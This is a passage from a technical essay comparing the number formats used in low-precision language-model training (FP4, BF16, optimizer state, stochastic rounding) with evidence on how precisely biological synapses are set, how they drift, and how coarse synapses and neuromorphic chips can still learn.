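| Optimizer state | BF16 | FP32 | probably FP32 | unconfirmed |
| Exempted from the low-precision format | embeddings, output layer, attention, normalization, expert selection | 16% of linear layers, embeddings, output layer, attention, normalization | last 15% of layers, embeddings, attention and latent projections, extra prediction modules | layers other than the experts |

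The three later runs did not need DeepSeek's workaround for sums, because the newer chips add up the products in higher precision and output the result in FP32.

### Half a byte and sixteen bytes

In training, the 12-billion-weight model needed 16 bytes per weight, 32 times the half byte that a 4-bit weight takes without its share of the scales. At 16 bytes per weight, a model of Ultra's size would take 8,800 GB in training, while the released 4-bit version takes 352 GB.

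The ratio overstates how much more precision learning needs, because a factor of 4 comes from storing four numbers instead of one. The gradient is also temporary. The program adds it up over a batch, uses it once and can then discard it, so only 12 of the 16 bytes carry information from one step to the next. And several of the four numbers can be shorter:

| Storage in training | Weight | Gradient | Adam's two averages | Bytes per weight |
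|---|---|---|---|---|
| All FP32 | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 12 |
| All BF16, with stochastic rounding | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 | 8 |
| FlashOptim | 3 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 7 |
| 8-bit gradients and average gradient | 2 | 1 | 1 + 2 | 6 |

The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the scheme in the last row, which shortens the master weights to 16 bits. Ozkara and colleagues found that 16-bit weights with stochastic rounding matched FP32 weights, but Liang and colleagues found that they did not.

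Adam's moving averages have been easier to store in fewer bits. DeepSeek kept them in BF16 with no observable degradation. FlashOptim, by Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, combined 8-bit averages with 24-bit weights and also had no measurable degradation.

How well BF16 works for storing an average depends on how quickly the average decays. BF16 averages failed in BERT's training with a multiplier of 0.999. But NVIDIA's multiplier of 0.95 makes the average squared gradient fall by 5% in a step with no gradient, a change BF16 can easily record.

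A running average of gradients is much harder to keep in four bits. Suppose the average is stored as the FP4 value 2, each step multiplies the old average by 0.9, and the next gradient is zero. The average should fall to 1.8, but the nearest FP4 value is still 2, so with ordinary rounding it can stay stuck for as long as the gradients are small. Stochastic rounding would move it to 1.5 in 40% of cases, but that jump is a quarter of the value.

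### An optimizer that keeps only signs

Some optimizers avoid fine averages altogether. Yu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *StoSignSGD*, move each weight up or down by a fixed step and use the gradient only to set the odds. Let *g* be the gradient and *G* the largest magnitude that this weight's gradient has had so far. The program draws a random number *n* between −1 and 1 and computes

sign(*g* + *Gn*)

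The result is +1 with probability (*G* + *g*)/(2*G*) and −1 otherwise, so its average is *g*/*G*. This amounts to stochastically rounding the gradient to +*G* or −*G*.

Karimireddy and colleagues' example shows why the odds matter. The gradient is 4 on a quarter of the steps and −1 on the rest, so plain signs move the weight the wrong way on average. Once *G* has reached 4, a gradient of 4 always gives +1, while a gradient of −1 gives −1 five times out of eight and +1 otherwise, for an average of −0.25. The overall average is ¼ × 1 − ¾ × 0.25 = 0.0625, which is positive like the true average gradient of 0.25, so the weight now moves the right way on average. The updates are noisy, because each one is a full step up or down while the average movement is only a sixteenth of a step.

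In its basic form, the method stores one running maximum per weight instead of Adam's two averages. A maximum suits low-precision storage better than an average because updating it doesn't require adding a small number to a large one.

Yu, Pan and colleagues trained three small language models in FP4. The largest had 474 million weights and was trained on 21 billion tokens. AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, diverged at every size. StoSignSGD stayed stable and scored 0.45, 0.44 and 1.13 points higher on language tests than Lion, another sign-based optimizer. Since Lion also ran in FP4, these figures don't show how much quality either optimizer lost relative to 16-bit training. AdamW's failure can't be due to 4-bit multiplication inputs alone, because NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super with AdamW in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. Harsher use of 4 bits, fewer safeguards or different settings could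 each explain it.

### Necessary parts and cautious choices

There is strong evidence for keeping the last layers in higher precision when training in NVFP4. NVIDIA's 1.2-billion-weight model trained stably with its last four blocks in BF16, or with the first two and the last two, but not with the first four. Even with the improved rounding method of Agrusa and colleagues, an 8-billion-weight model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every layer was in NVFP4. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, it finished 1 trillion tokens less than 1.2% above BF16. In an 8-billion-weight model trained on 160 billion tokens, Hu found that putting the last four blocks in BF16 cut the gap from 1.34% to 0.87% and slowed training by only about 2%.

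Other 4-bit formats may not need this exemption. Taghian and colleagues simulated 4-bit training with only the embedding and output layers exempt. Without other remedies, HiFloat4 ended 1.55% above full-precision training, while NVFP4 diverged unless it had its array-wide scale. But the 8-billion-weight NVFP4 model seemed to train normally for 300 billion tokens before it failed, so only a long run can show whether HiFloat4 avoids the problem.

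NVIDIA kept more of its 12-billion-weight model in high precision than necessary. It left the first two and last eight of the 62 blocks in BF16, a choice it calls conservative. Training remained stable when it continued the run from the 3.43-trillion-token point with only the last four blocks in BF16.

Ultra's failure at 8 trillion tokens is direct evidence that FP32 sums were necessary for weight gradients in the output layer. That layer combined gradients of very different sizes, so the result may not apply to other layers. Ozkara and colleagues kept all gradients in BF16 without trouble in models of up to 6.7 billion weights.

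Training also needs some way to preserve small weight updates, though not necessarily a high-precision master copy of the weights. The closest substitute is Nikdan and colleagues' method, which feeds the rounding error back through the optimizer. It works best with stochastic rounding, which some chips lack, and its remaining error can be higher with ordinary rounding. None of the four large runs is known to have trained without master weights.

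The evidence for FP32 sums inside multiplications is less direct. DeepSeek justifies them with a test multiplication in which 14-bit sums produced a 2% error, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* credits them, together with the fine scaling, for the small loss of accuracy in FP8 training. Neither result shows how a full training run with 14-bit sums would have gone. Keeping the optimizer's averages in FP32 looks like a cautious choice, since DeepSeek successfully kept them in BF16.

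Developers also keep many smaller components in high precision out of caution and because doing so adds little training time. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both cite stability as the reason for keeping embeddings, attention and normalization in higher precision, but we can't tell which of these exemptions matter from a run that makes them all at once. DeepSeek adds that some of these operations take so little compute that they can stay in higher precision. In Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA kept the latent projections, which shrink the data before it reaches the experts, in BF16 because this barely changed the time per training step.

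## How finely synapses are set and how irregularly they change

Training programs store weights in 16 or 32 bits mainly because a single update is tiny compared with the weight it changes. Whether synapses face the same problem depends on how many strengths a synapse can reliably take, how much one plastic change alters its strength, and how much that strength drifts when the animal isn't learning.

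### Pairs of synapses with the same history

Most synapses that raise the receiving cell's voltage sit on spines, tiny knobs on the dendrites (the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs). A spine with a larger head usually has a larger contact area and more receptors, and the sending cell has more transmitter ready to release there. Neuroscientists therefore use spine size as a stand-in for synaptic strength.

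Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used spine size as a measure of synaptic strength to estimate how precisely experience sets a synapse. Sometimes one axon, the output fiber of a neuron, makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and are exposed to the same activity in the receiving cell. If this shared history set their strength exactly, their spines would be the same size, so the difference in size measures how imprecise the process is.

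The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometer block of tissue from area CA1 of an adult rat's hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. They found ten usable pairs among the block's 287 complete spines, and seven more in two other rats. The volume of the spine heads varied 60-fold across the block, but in the median pair the standard deviation of the two volumes was only 8.3% of their mean. Pairs of small spines matched as closely as pairs of large ones.

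To turn this into a number of sizes, Bartol and colleagues imagined a row of target sizes, each blurred by 8.3%, and spaced them so that 69% of the spines aiming for a size would land in its own interval. On a bell curve, 69% of cases lie within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean, so each size has to be

1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 ≈ 1.17

times the one before. The number of such steps in a 60-fold range is

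log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26

and log₂(26) is 4.7 bits. The 69% is a convention borrowed from research on perception. At 76% the count falls to 23, and if 95% of spines had to land in the right interval, the same formula would give 14 or 15 sizes, or 3.9 bits.

The steps between sizes grow in proportion to the size, as they do in floating-point numbers. There are about 4.5 sizes per doubling, close to the four that a format with two mantissa bits provides. Spine size is continuous, though, and the count of 26 only describes how much noise blurs it. This matters for learning because noise leaves the average effect of small changes intact, whereas ordinary rounding to a grid would erase them.

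Even 8.3% is surprisingly precise for a synapse, since many spikes arrive and release nothing. Suppose that a synapse sets its size by counting releases, and that each spike causes one with probability *p*. After *n* spikes, the standard deviation of the count, divided by its mean, is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). Reducing this ratio to 0.083 takes 145 spikes if *p* is 0.5 and 1,306 if *p* is 0.1. At one spike per second, 1,306 spikes take 22 minutes. Something in the spine would have to store the running average during that time, and Bartol and colleagues suggest the enzyme CaMKII, which adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

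### How far to trust the 4.7 bits

Bartol and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because errors in measuring the spines add to the differences within pairs, so the real match can only be closer. This argument doesn't rule out that the 17 pairs are unrepresentative, or that size is more precise than strength. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, point out that strong stimulation can enlarge a spine two or three hours before the receptor-bearing area beneath its membrane grows to match.

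Later work by the same group found fewer sizes in another part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) compared untreated tissue with tissue in which long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening that follows intense stimulation, had been induced. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) then applied Shannon's information theory, which also accounts for how evenly spines are spread across the sizes. Twenty-four equally common sizes would carry 4.6 bits, but the estimate for CA1 is 4.1 bits.

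| Tissue | Original type of estimate | Estimate from information theory |
|---|---|---|
| CA1 | 26 sizes, 4.7 bits | 24 sizes, 4.1 bits |
| Dentate gyrus, untreated | 6.5 sizes, 2.7 bits | 5 sizes, 2 bits |
| Dentate gyrus, after LTP | 12.9 sizes, 3.7 bits | 10 sizes, 3 bits |

A third method gave lower figures for the hippocampus as a whole. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) estimates the information in spine volume at 2.7 to 2.8 bits in the rat hippocampus, and the information in spines across several mammalian brains at 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or 4 to 10 distinguishable states.

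The original formula also lacks a baseline. Bartol and colleagues found that spines on the same axon but on different dendrites matched no better than spines picked at random, with a typical deviation of 39%. Putting 0.39 into the formula still gives 7 sizes, or 2.8 bits, although these pairs show no sign of a common history. So part of any such count reflects the wide range of spine sizes, and the evidence for precise control in CA1 is the difference between 7 sizes and 26.

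A more serious problem is that synapse pairs in other data match poorly. Dvorkin and Ziv examined 124 pairs with the same axon and dendrite in a published reconstruction of mouse cortex, and found a correlation of only 0.23 between the areas of the two contacts. The correlation was the same in their own pairs, from cultured rat neurons. They also calculate that the spine volumes in Bartol's 17 pairs differed by a factor of about 2 on average. Badly matched pairs affect an average more than a median, but a factor of 2 is still hard to reconcile with a typical deviation of 8.3%. Synapses may be set more precisely in the hippocampus than in the cortex, but for synapses in general, 2 to 5 bits is a fairer summary than 4.7.

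### Jumps and graded changes

These anatomical measurements do not show how a synapse changes size. To learn that, researchers have to observe a single synapse as it changes. They usually do this at the connections from area CA3 of the hippocampus to CA1, where two connected cells typically have only one synapse between them.

In *All-or-none potentiation at CA3-CA1 synapses* (1998), Petersen, Malenka and colleagues recorded from what were probably single connections and saw each one jump from its starting strength to a higher one. The connections needed different amounts of stimulation to jump.

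O'Connor, Wittenberg and Wang (2005), in *Graded bidirectional synaptic plasticity is composed of switch-like unitary events*, extended this to weakening. They used slices from rats two to three weeks old and turned the stimulating current down until it seemed to excite a single axon. Then they paired its spikes with a voltage change in the receiving cell, a large one to strengthen the synapse or a small one to weaken it. In 37 experiments they recorded 21 increases and 12 decreases. The average response rose from 5.9 to 12.1 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere) in the increases and fell from 11.8 to 5.5 in the decreases. Their best estimate of how long a change took was zero seconds, with an upper limit of 51 seconds.

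The synapses behaved as if each had only two levels. The weakening procedure worked on only one of seven fresh synapses in the longer recordings, but on seven of ten that had just become stronger. About three quarters of synapses seemed to start at their low level. The levels varied between synapses, so a population could still show a wide range of strengths.

When O'Connor and colleagues stimulated many synapses at once, the total response rose smoothly because individual synapses jumped in strength at different times, after anywhere from 1 to 26 pairings. Stochastic rounding similarly makes the average of many weights change smoothly, even though each weight changes in steps.

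Enoki, Hu and colleagues (2009) reached the opposite conclusion, that single synapses strengthen and weaken in graded steps, mostly because the probability of releasing transmitter changes. They too studied the CA3–CA1 connection in rat slices, from adolescent animals, but combined electrical recording with calcium imaging of individual spines. Imaging shows whether a particular synapse responded to a spike, whereas an electrode can pick up several synapses without the experimenter knowing.

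Differences in what each method can detect may partly explain the conflict. In O'Connor's recordings, a spike released transmitter about 54% of the time. With that much randomness, two averages of 100 responses each would typically differ by about 13% even if nothing had changed, so an increase of 10% would be very hard to see. The method was therefore best at finding jumps by a factor of two. But this limit doesn't explain why synapses that had jumped up were so much easier to weaken than fresh ones, and that difference is the better evidence for two levels.

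O'Connor and colleagues also followed each change for only 10 minutes on average, and they expect that later changes may be more continuous. In *Long-term depression triggers the selective elimination of weakly integrated synapses*, Wiegert and Oertner (2013) note that electrical recordings from inside a cell can usually follow a single synapse for only an hour, while rats can keep specific memories for weeks. They used light to stimulate and monitor synapses for seven days, and found that weakening a synapse can lead to its disappearance.

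A doubling in size spans four or five of the sizes that Bartol and colleagues could distinguish. If single changes are usually this large, a synapse can record each one without storing its strength precisely, but each change overwrites much of what the synapse had stored. If natural changes are much smaller than those laboratory stimulation produces, they could accumulate in a noisy but continuous strength. The experiments don't show which is more common in a living animal.

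### Drift without activity

An FP32 weight keeps its value until the program changes it. A synapse changes even when its neurons are silent.

Minerbi and colleagues (2009), in *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity*, fluorescently labeled PSD-95, a protein whose quantity tracks synapse size, in cultured rat cortical neurons. They photographed the same synapses every half hour for days. The overall distribution of sizes stayed fairly steady, but individual synapses kept changing rank within it. When a toxin stopped all spikes, this reshuffling slowed to about half its former rate but continued. Imaging noise was not the cause, because dead, chemically fixed neurons showed almost no change.

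Activity also stabilized synapse sizes. In active networks, large synapses tended to shrink and small ones to grow. Without activity, this tendency vanished and the sizes spread out. Rubinski and Ziv (2015), in *Remodeling and Tenacity of Inhibitory Synapses*, found that inhibitory synapses, which lower the receiving cell's voltage, also keep changing size without activity.

The table adds two measurements from a survey in Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*.

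| Preparation | Measure | Normal | Activity or plasticity blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultured rat cortex (Dvorkin and Ziv) | Highest minus lowest size in 48 hours, relative to the mean | 37% | 23–24% |
| Cultured rat cortex (Minerbi and colleagues) | Change in size ranking after 30 hours (0.67 is chance) | about 0.4 | about 0.3 |
| Cultured rat hippocampus (survey) | Spines gained and lost per day | 32.8% | 22.0% |
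| Visual cortex of living mice in enriched surroundings (survey) | Spines gained and lost in two days | 15% | 7–8% |

Between half and three quarters of the change remains in each case. The second row may be consistent with the halved rate that Minerbi and colleagues report, though the two seem to conflict. The distance covered in a random walk grows with the square root of time, so a walk at half the rate would still cover 71% of the distance.

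Silencing a network is not a clean way to isolate drift, because it also makes synapses grow in compensation. Dvorkin and Ziv therefore used pairs of synapses in active networks too. They tracked 91 pairs with the same axon and dendrite and correlated the changes in their sizes over two days. If activity alone drove the changes, each pair should have moved together. The correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.06 for synapses on different axons in an earlier set of experiments. Perfectly matched changes, which they simulated by varying the brightness of the laser, gave only 0.78 because of measurement error. The shares of the change are then:

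- shared activity history: (0.34 − 0.06) / 0.78 ≈ 36%
- processes affecting the whole cell: 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 8%
- independent drift at each synapse: (0.78 − 0.34) / 0.78 ≈ 56%

Cultures of young neurons may exaggerate the drift. In one study in the survey, 74% of spines in a touch-sensitive part of the cortex of living adult mice were still there after 18 months, but their head diameters deviated by more than 25% on average. In the auditory cortex, more than 70% of spines changed in size by more than half within 20 days.

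### Drift compared with learned change

Dvorkin and Ziv compare the 37% range in their cultures with the average enlargement of 33% that LTP produced in cultured brain slices. For living cortex, they cite an average change of 44% in contact size in mice that stayed in their home cages, compared with 50% or less after stimulation in the laboratory. Drift and learned change thus look about equally large. These comparisons are rough, because a range between extremes is wider than the net change over the same period, and a mouse in its cage may still be learning.

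Treating changes in spine size as a random walk gives a rough time scale. A random walk's range is on average about 1.6 times its typical net change, so the 23–24% range in silent cultures corresponds to a net drift of about 15% in two days. Drift would then typically equal a learned increase of 50% after (50/15)² ≈ 11 two-day periods, or about three weeks. Fine digits would be lost much sooner, because an uncertainty of 15% after two days leaves fewer than three meaningful mantissa bits (log₂(1/0.15) ≈ 2.7). Spine size therefore could not serve as a long-lasting counterpart of a 32-bit master weight.

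This estimate also makes Bartol's closely matched pairs harder to explain. Two identical spines, each drifting independently by 15%, would differ about as much as his median pair after roughly two days. Either hippocampal synapses in living adults drift more slowly than cultured ones, or shared activity keeps returning paired spines to similar sizes, or those 17 pairs matched unusually well.

A memory can last longer than the individual synapses that store it if it depends on many of them. When a response depends on the sum of 100 synapses, independent drift of 15% in each changes the average by 1.5%, and the average takes 100 times as long as a single synapse to reach any given error. Dvorkin and Ziv cite an estimate that learning one motor skill involves about 410,000 synapses in a mouse's motor cortex. On its own, however, having many synapses only delays the loss, and it doesn't help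 against drift that affects the whole cell.

The brain could also correct the errors as they arise, for example by replaying old activity. Raman and O'Leary worked out how much correction would be best. In a simplified version of their argument, each period brings random drift of size *d* and a correction of size *c* that moves the synapses downhill on the slope of the error, *g*. If the error surface has curvature *h*, the expected change in error is

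−*cg* + ½*hc*² + ½*hd*²

Drift goes uphill as often as downhill, but on a surface that curves upward the uphill moves cost more than the downhill moves gain, which gives the last term. The middle term is the cost of overshooting. Once the error is steady, the total is zero and the slope is

*g* = ½*h*(*c* + *d*²/*c*)

A gentler slope means that the network is closer to its best setting, and *g* is smallest when *c* equals *d*. Halving or doubling the correction makes the slope 25% steeper. An accurate correction mostly follows directions in which the surface curves more sharply than average. Overshooting does more harm in those directions, so the best *c* is lower than *d*.

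On this account, drift should make up at least half of all synaptic change in a brain that maintains its memories well, which roughly matches the experimental results. This match doesn't prove that brains work this way, since a brain that corrected nothing would also show mostly drift. In Raman and O'Leary's simulation, individual weights kept drifting while the network's performance held steady. But the simulated network calculated its corrections with a full backward pass, and it is unknown whether synapses have access to anything as accurate.

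## Learning with coarse synapses and random changes

A synapse whose strength can only double or halve can still learn in small steps on average, as long as it changes rarely. Learning this way is noisy, and it limits how long the synapse's memories last.

### Small chances of large changes

If a synapse has only two possible strengths, 0 and 1, it can't increase by 0.01 when learning requires it, but it can jump from 0 to 1 with a probability of 1%. Its expected change is then 0.01, as with stochastic rounding. If 10,000 such synapses start at 0, about 100 of them jump, with a standard deviation of about 10, so their total strength rises by roughly the right amount. With only 100 synapses, the expected number of jumps is one, and 37% of the time there are none.

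The likeness is limited because a synapse that is already at 1 can't go higher, whereas a BF16 weight rarely reaches its maximum value. If half of the synapses are at 1, the same event raises the total by only half as much as it would if all were at 0.

A more important difference is that stochastic rounding gets its odds from a new weight that the program has already calculated at high precision, whereas a synapse needs no such number. Its chemistry only has to make a jump more likely after some kinds of activity than after others. Nobody knows how closely those odds follow a gradient.

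The chance of a jump must depend on the size of the gradient, though. If every event has the same chance of causing a jump, the synapse responds only to the gradient's sign and can drift the wrong way. This happens in Karimireddy and colleagues' example, where a gradient of −1 is three times as common as a gradient of 4. To drift the right way there, the synapse must be more than three times as likely to jump after a gradient of 4 as after a gradient of −1.

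Raman and O'Leary (2018) give the general requirement for learning in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*. Over a short time, the change in a network's error is the sum, over all synapses, of each synapse's change times the slope of the error with respect to that synapse. If the error falls, the changes must have gone against the slopes on average. So a learning rule based on errors has to approximate the gradient, though no part of the brain has to calculate it explicitly.

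### Why fast learning means fast forgetting

In the early 1990s, a group led by the physicist Daniel Amit tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) recounts that new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store practically nothing. Theories from the 1980s had predicted that capacity would grow in proportion to the network's size, but they left out the limits on how strong or weak a real component can become. With those limits, capacity grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, according to *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (Fusi, 2017).

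A simple version of Amit and Fusi's analysis has *N* synapses, each with a strength of +1 or −1. Each new memory randomly sets a target of +1 or −1 for every synapse. A synapse whose strength differs from its target switches with probability *q*.

1. Before a memory arrives, half of the synapses match it by chance. A share *q* of the other half then switches. If a match counts as +1 and a mismatch as −1, the average score per synapse rises from 0 to *q*, and the total rises to *qN*.
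2. A memory that the network never stored would also get a score by chance, typically about √*N* above or below zero. The new memory's signal is therefore *q*√*N* times the noise.
3. Each later memory leaves a synapse alone with probability 1 − *q*, and otherwise gives it a strength that has nothing to do with the old memory. After *t* more memories, the signal is about *q*√*N* × exp(−*qt*).
4. The memory disappears into the noise when this falls to 1, which happens at

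*t* = (1/*q*) × ln(*q*√*N*)

With 10,000 synapses, √*N* is 100:

| Switching probability | Initial signal, relative to noise | Further memories until it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 23 |
| 0.027 | 2.7 | 37 |
| 0.015 | 1.5 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

(The exponential is an approximation. The exact decay, a factor of 1 − *q* per memory, gives 22 instead of 23 in the second row.)

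A higher switching probability makes each new memory stronger but also makes later memories erase it sooner. Memories last longest when the switching probability *q* is *e*/√*N*, where *e* is about 2.718, which gives a lifetime of √*N*/*e*. At that rate, even a new memory is faint, because its signal starts at only 2.7 times the noise.

Memory lifetime grows more slowly than the number of synapses. If *N* rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and *q* stays at 0.1, the lifetime only doubles, from 23 memories to 46. If *q* takes its best value for each *N*, the lifetime rises tenfold, from 37 to 368. *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses* (2008) finds the same square-root scaling for stored information. The best switching probability and the information per synapse both fall as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of synapses, so a hundred times as many synapses hold about ten times as much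 information.

Memories fade quickly in this model because each new memory can change every synapse. According to *A Mathematical Analysis of Memory Lifetime in a simple Network Model of Memory* (2019), Amit and Fusi concluded that the best capacity requires sparse coding, in which each memory involves only a few of the neurons. If each memory addresses a random tenth of the 10,000 synapses and *q* is 0.1, the same formula gives a lifetime of 115 memories instead of 23. The initial signal drops from 10 to 3.2, since only 1,000 synapses carry it, but later memories disturb each of those synapses a tenth as often.

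### Four-bit synapses on chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons and synapses in circuits. Synapses take up most of the chip, so engineers want to know how coarse they can be. Pfeil, Potjans and colleagues (2012), in *Is a 4-Bit Synaptic Weight Resolution Enough?*, studied a design with 4-bit weights and about 40 million synapses on one silicon wafer. Its learning rule was spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which strengthens a synapse when its spikes arrive shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weakens it when they arrive shortly after.

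The test simulated a neuron with 20 inputs, ten of which tended to fire together while the other ten fired independently. The synapses from the first ten should become stronger. After 2,000 simulated seconds, the two groups of weights differed significantly with 4-bit precision. With 8-bit weights, the separation was as clear as with floating-point numbers.

In addition to its 4-bit weight, each synapse had two analog sums, one for evidence for strengthening and one for evidence for weakening. The weight changed only when one of these sums reached a threshold, which corresponded to 36 typical pairs of spikes in the 4-bit version and 12 in the 8-bit version. With a threshold of 15 pairs, some of the 4-bit weights could not change, because rounding returned them to the value they already had.

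These sums mattered more than the precision of the weights. To save wiring, the existing chip cleared both sums whenever either reached its threshold. In the simulation, this stopped the neuron from telling the two groups apart, even with 8-bit weights, because frequent strengthening events kept erasing the evidence for weakening. Manufacturing differences also limited the benefit of finer weights. Pfeil and colleagues measured variations of around 20% in the circuits of a related chip, and these did more harm in the simulation than rounding the weights to 4 bits.

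### Random updates at four bits

In *Reward-based learning under hardware constraints*, Friedmann, Frémaux and colleagues (2013) compared ordinary and probabilistic updates in simulations of a proposed extension to a chip of this family. Five neurons with 250 inputs each had to learn to fire at particular moments. The only feedback was a reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each trial, based on how closely the spikes matched the target. Each synapse kept a decaying trace of its recent spike timing, so a late reward could still affect the right synapses. The table gives the average reward at the end of 10,000 trials.

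| Weights | Final reward |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.54 |
| 8 bits, ordinary rounding | 0.53 |
| 6 bits, ordinary rounding | 0.52 |
| 4 bits, ordinary rounding | 0.37 |
| 4 bits, probabilistic updates | 0.46 |
| Continuous, with equivalent random noise | 0.45 |

At 4 bits, ordinary rounding discarded every update smaller than a thirtieth of the weight range, and many weights ended up near where they had started. Probabilistic updates recovered about half of the lost reward. The rest was lost to the random noise that probabilistic rounding adds, rather than to having only 16 possible strengths. When Friedmann and colleagues added the same amount of noise to continuous weights, the final reward was practically the same as with 4 bits (last row), although the continuous weights reached it faster.

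In a further test, the processor could read only whether a trace had passed a threshold, not its value, so all the synapses that changed in a given trial changed by the same amount. The reward with 6 or 8 bits rose slightly, to 0.59, and with probabilistic 4-bit updates it was 0.48. With ordinary 4-bit rounding it fell to 0.27. In this test, at least, learning depended less on a finely graded signal than on a way to preserve small changes.

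This task suits coarse weights, though. The learning rule pushed many continuous weights to the top or bottom of their range, where a few bits describe them well. Repeated runs with continuous weights also ended at quite different settings, typically a fifth of the weight range away from the average, so the task has many solutions and rounded weights don't have to match a particular one.

In a larger test, the problem appeared only later in training. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Synapse Memory Structure for Reconfigurable Digital Neuromorphic Hardware*, used STDP to train a layer of 256 neurons on images of handwritten digits. About 200,000 synapses connected the pixels to the layer, and a separate high-precision classifier identified the digit from the layer's activity. With floating-point weights, accuracy was still improving after 15,000 images. With 3-bit weights it peaked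 earlier, and with 2-bit weights it began to fall markedly after about 3,000 images.

Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to the size of the smallest possible change. With coarse weights, a neuron quickly becomes oversensitive to one image, so it keeps losing what it learned from others. They consider random updates necessary for weights this coarse. They also gave all the synapses from one input a shared scale, like the scale of an FP4 block. With a 4-bit scale, the smallest change could be up to 16 times smaller, and the late decline was less severe.

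### Analog memory and digital sums

Some experimental chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up in a shared wire, so the array carries out a layer's forward multiplication in one step. Voltage pulses change the conductance, but two identical pulses can have different effects, and a pulse that raises the conductance may not undo one that lowers it. Like a synapse, such a cell has a continuous strength that the learning process can't set precisely.

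Random pulses can also multiply inputs by output slopes to get the weight gradients. If a row of the array carries random pulses 30% of the time, a column carries them 20% of the time, and a cell changes only when two pulses coincide, the cell changes 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). The average change is therefore proportional to the product, and the chip doesn't have to calculate the product explicitly. A synapse that responds to coinciding spikes could do something similar, but only if the receiving neuron's activity carried information about the slope.

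Another approach keeps a digital sum of each weight's updates and sends a pulse to the cell only when the sum reaches the typical change from one pulse. If a pulse typically changes a weight by about 0.01 and each update is 0.0004, the chip adds up 25 updates in digital memory, sends one pulse and subtracts 0.01 from the sum. If the pulse moves the weight by only 0.006, the sum doesn't account for the missing 0.004 unless the chip measures the cell afterwards. But the next forward pass uses the actual weight, so later gradients can correct the error.

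This design resembles Bonin's binary weights with their 8-bit buffers, and Pfeil and colleagues' synapses with their analog sums. In all three, the part that transmits the signal is coarse, and a separate part stores the small changes. A successful test of such a chip is therefore weak evidence that learning works with coarse storage alone.

### How much noise a memory network tolerates

In *A Balanced Memory Network*, Roudi and Latham (2007) asked how precise each synaptic change has to be in a network of realistic, irregularly firing neurons. Each memory in their model is a group of neurons that keep one another active, which may also be how the brain holds something in mind for a few seconds. Each neuron receives *K* connections, and the network stores *p* memories.

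In suitable units, a typical background connection has a strength of 1/√*K*, and storing one memory changes a connection by about 1/*K*. With *K* = 10,000 connections, the strength is 0.01 and the change is 0.0001, so learning seems to require changes accurate to well under 1% of a synapse's strength. Measurements of real synapses make such accuracy seem unlikely.

The requirement is in fact much looser, because recalling a memory adds up many synapses at once. The *K* intended changes all push in the same direction, so together they contribute *K* × 1/*K* = 1. Suppose that each change also comes with a random error of size σ. After *p* memories, a synapse has collected an error of about σ√*p*, and the sum over *K* synapses has an error of σ√(*pK*). Recall still works if this is no larger than about 1, which allows

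σ ≈ 1/√(*pK*)

The error can therefore exceed the intended change by a factor of √(*K*/*p*). In Roudi and Latham's simulations, a network could store about *K*/100 memories, or 100 memories for 10,000 connections. The tolerable error is then 0.001, ten times the intended change of 0.0001. That error is still only a tenth of a background connection, so there is a limit to how coarse the synapse can be. The tolerable error shrinks as the network stores more memories.

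The paper also considers synapses that make rare jumps as large as a background connection. For the average change to remain 1/*K*, a jump of 1/√*K* must happen with a probability of 1/√*K*, which is 1% here. The variance of each change is then 1/√*K* × (1/√*K*)², or *K*^(−3/2), compared with at most about *K*^(−2) for a steady change of 1/*K*. Because the noise variance grows by a factor of √*K*, the number of memories must fall by the same factor, from the order of *K* to the order of √*K*. This limit comes from interference between memories, and a network that exceeds it can lose all of them at once. The two-level model has the same square-root limit, but because of overwriting.

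Sparse coding may not increase such a network's capacity either. In simpler models, capacity is inversely proportional to the share of neurons each memory uses. Roudi and Latham found that in networks with realistic background connections and activity, this relation no longer holds, and very sparse memories make the active neurons fire at unrealistically high rates.

### Extra synapses in place of finer ones

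If each synapse is coarse, the brain could use several where a computer uses one number, and neurons in the mammalian cortex do often make several synapses onto the same cell. But the number of synapses needed roughly doubles with each additional bit. Fifteen equal two-level synapses in parallel have 16 possible totals, as many as a 4-bit number has values. Eight bits take 255 synapses, and the 13 bits needed in the BF16 example would take 8,191, about as many connections as a cortical neuron has in total.

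Redundancy is more useful against noise during learning. Raman and O'Leary trained simulated networks of different sizes on tasks that even the smallest could learn perfectly, using gradients with random errors added. The larger networks learned faster and ended with less error. But when each synapse also fluctuated independently, performance improved with size only up to a point and then got worse.

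A simplified version of their argument replaces one synapse with *n* parallel synapses whose strengths add up. In each period, learning moves the total by *c* in the right direction. Two kinds of noise disturb it:

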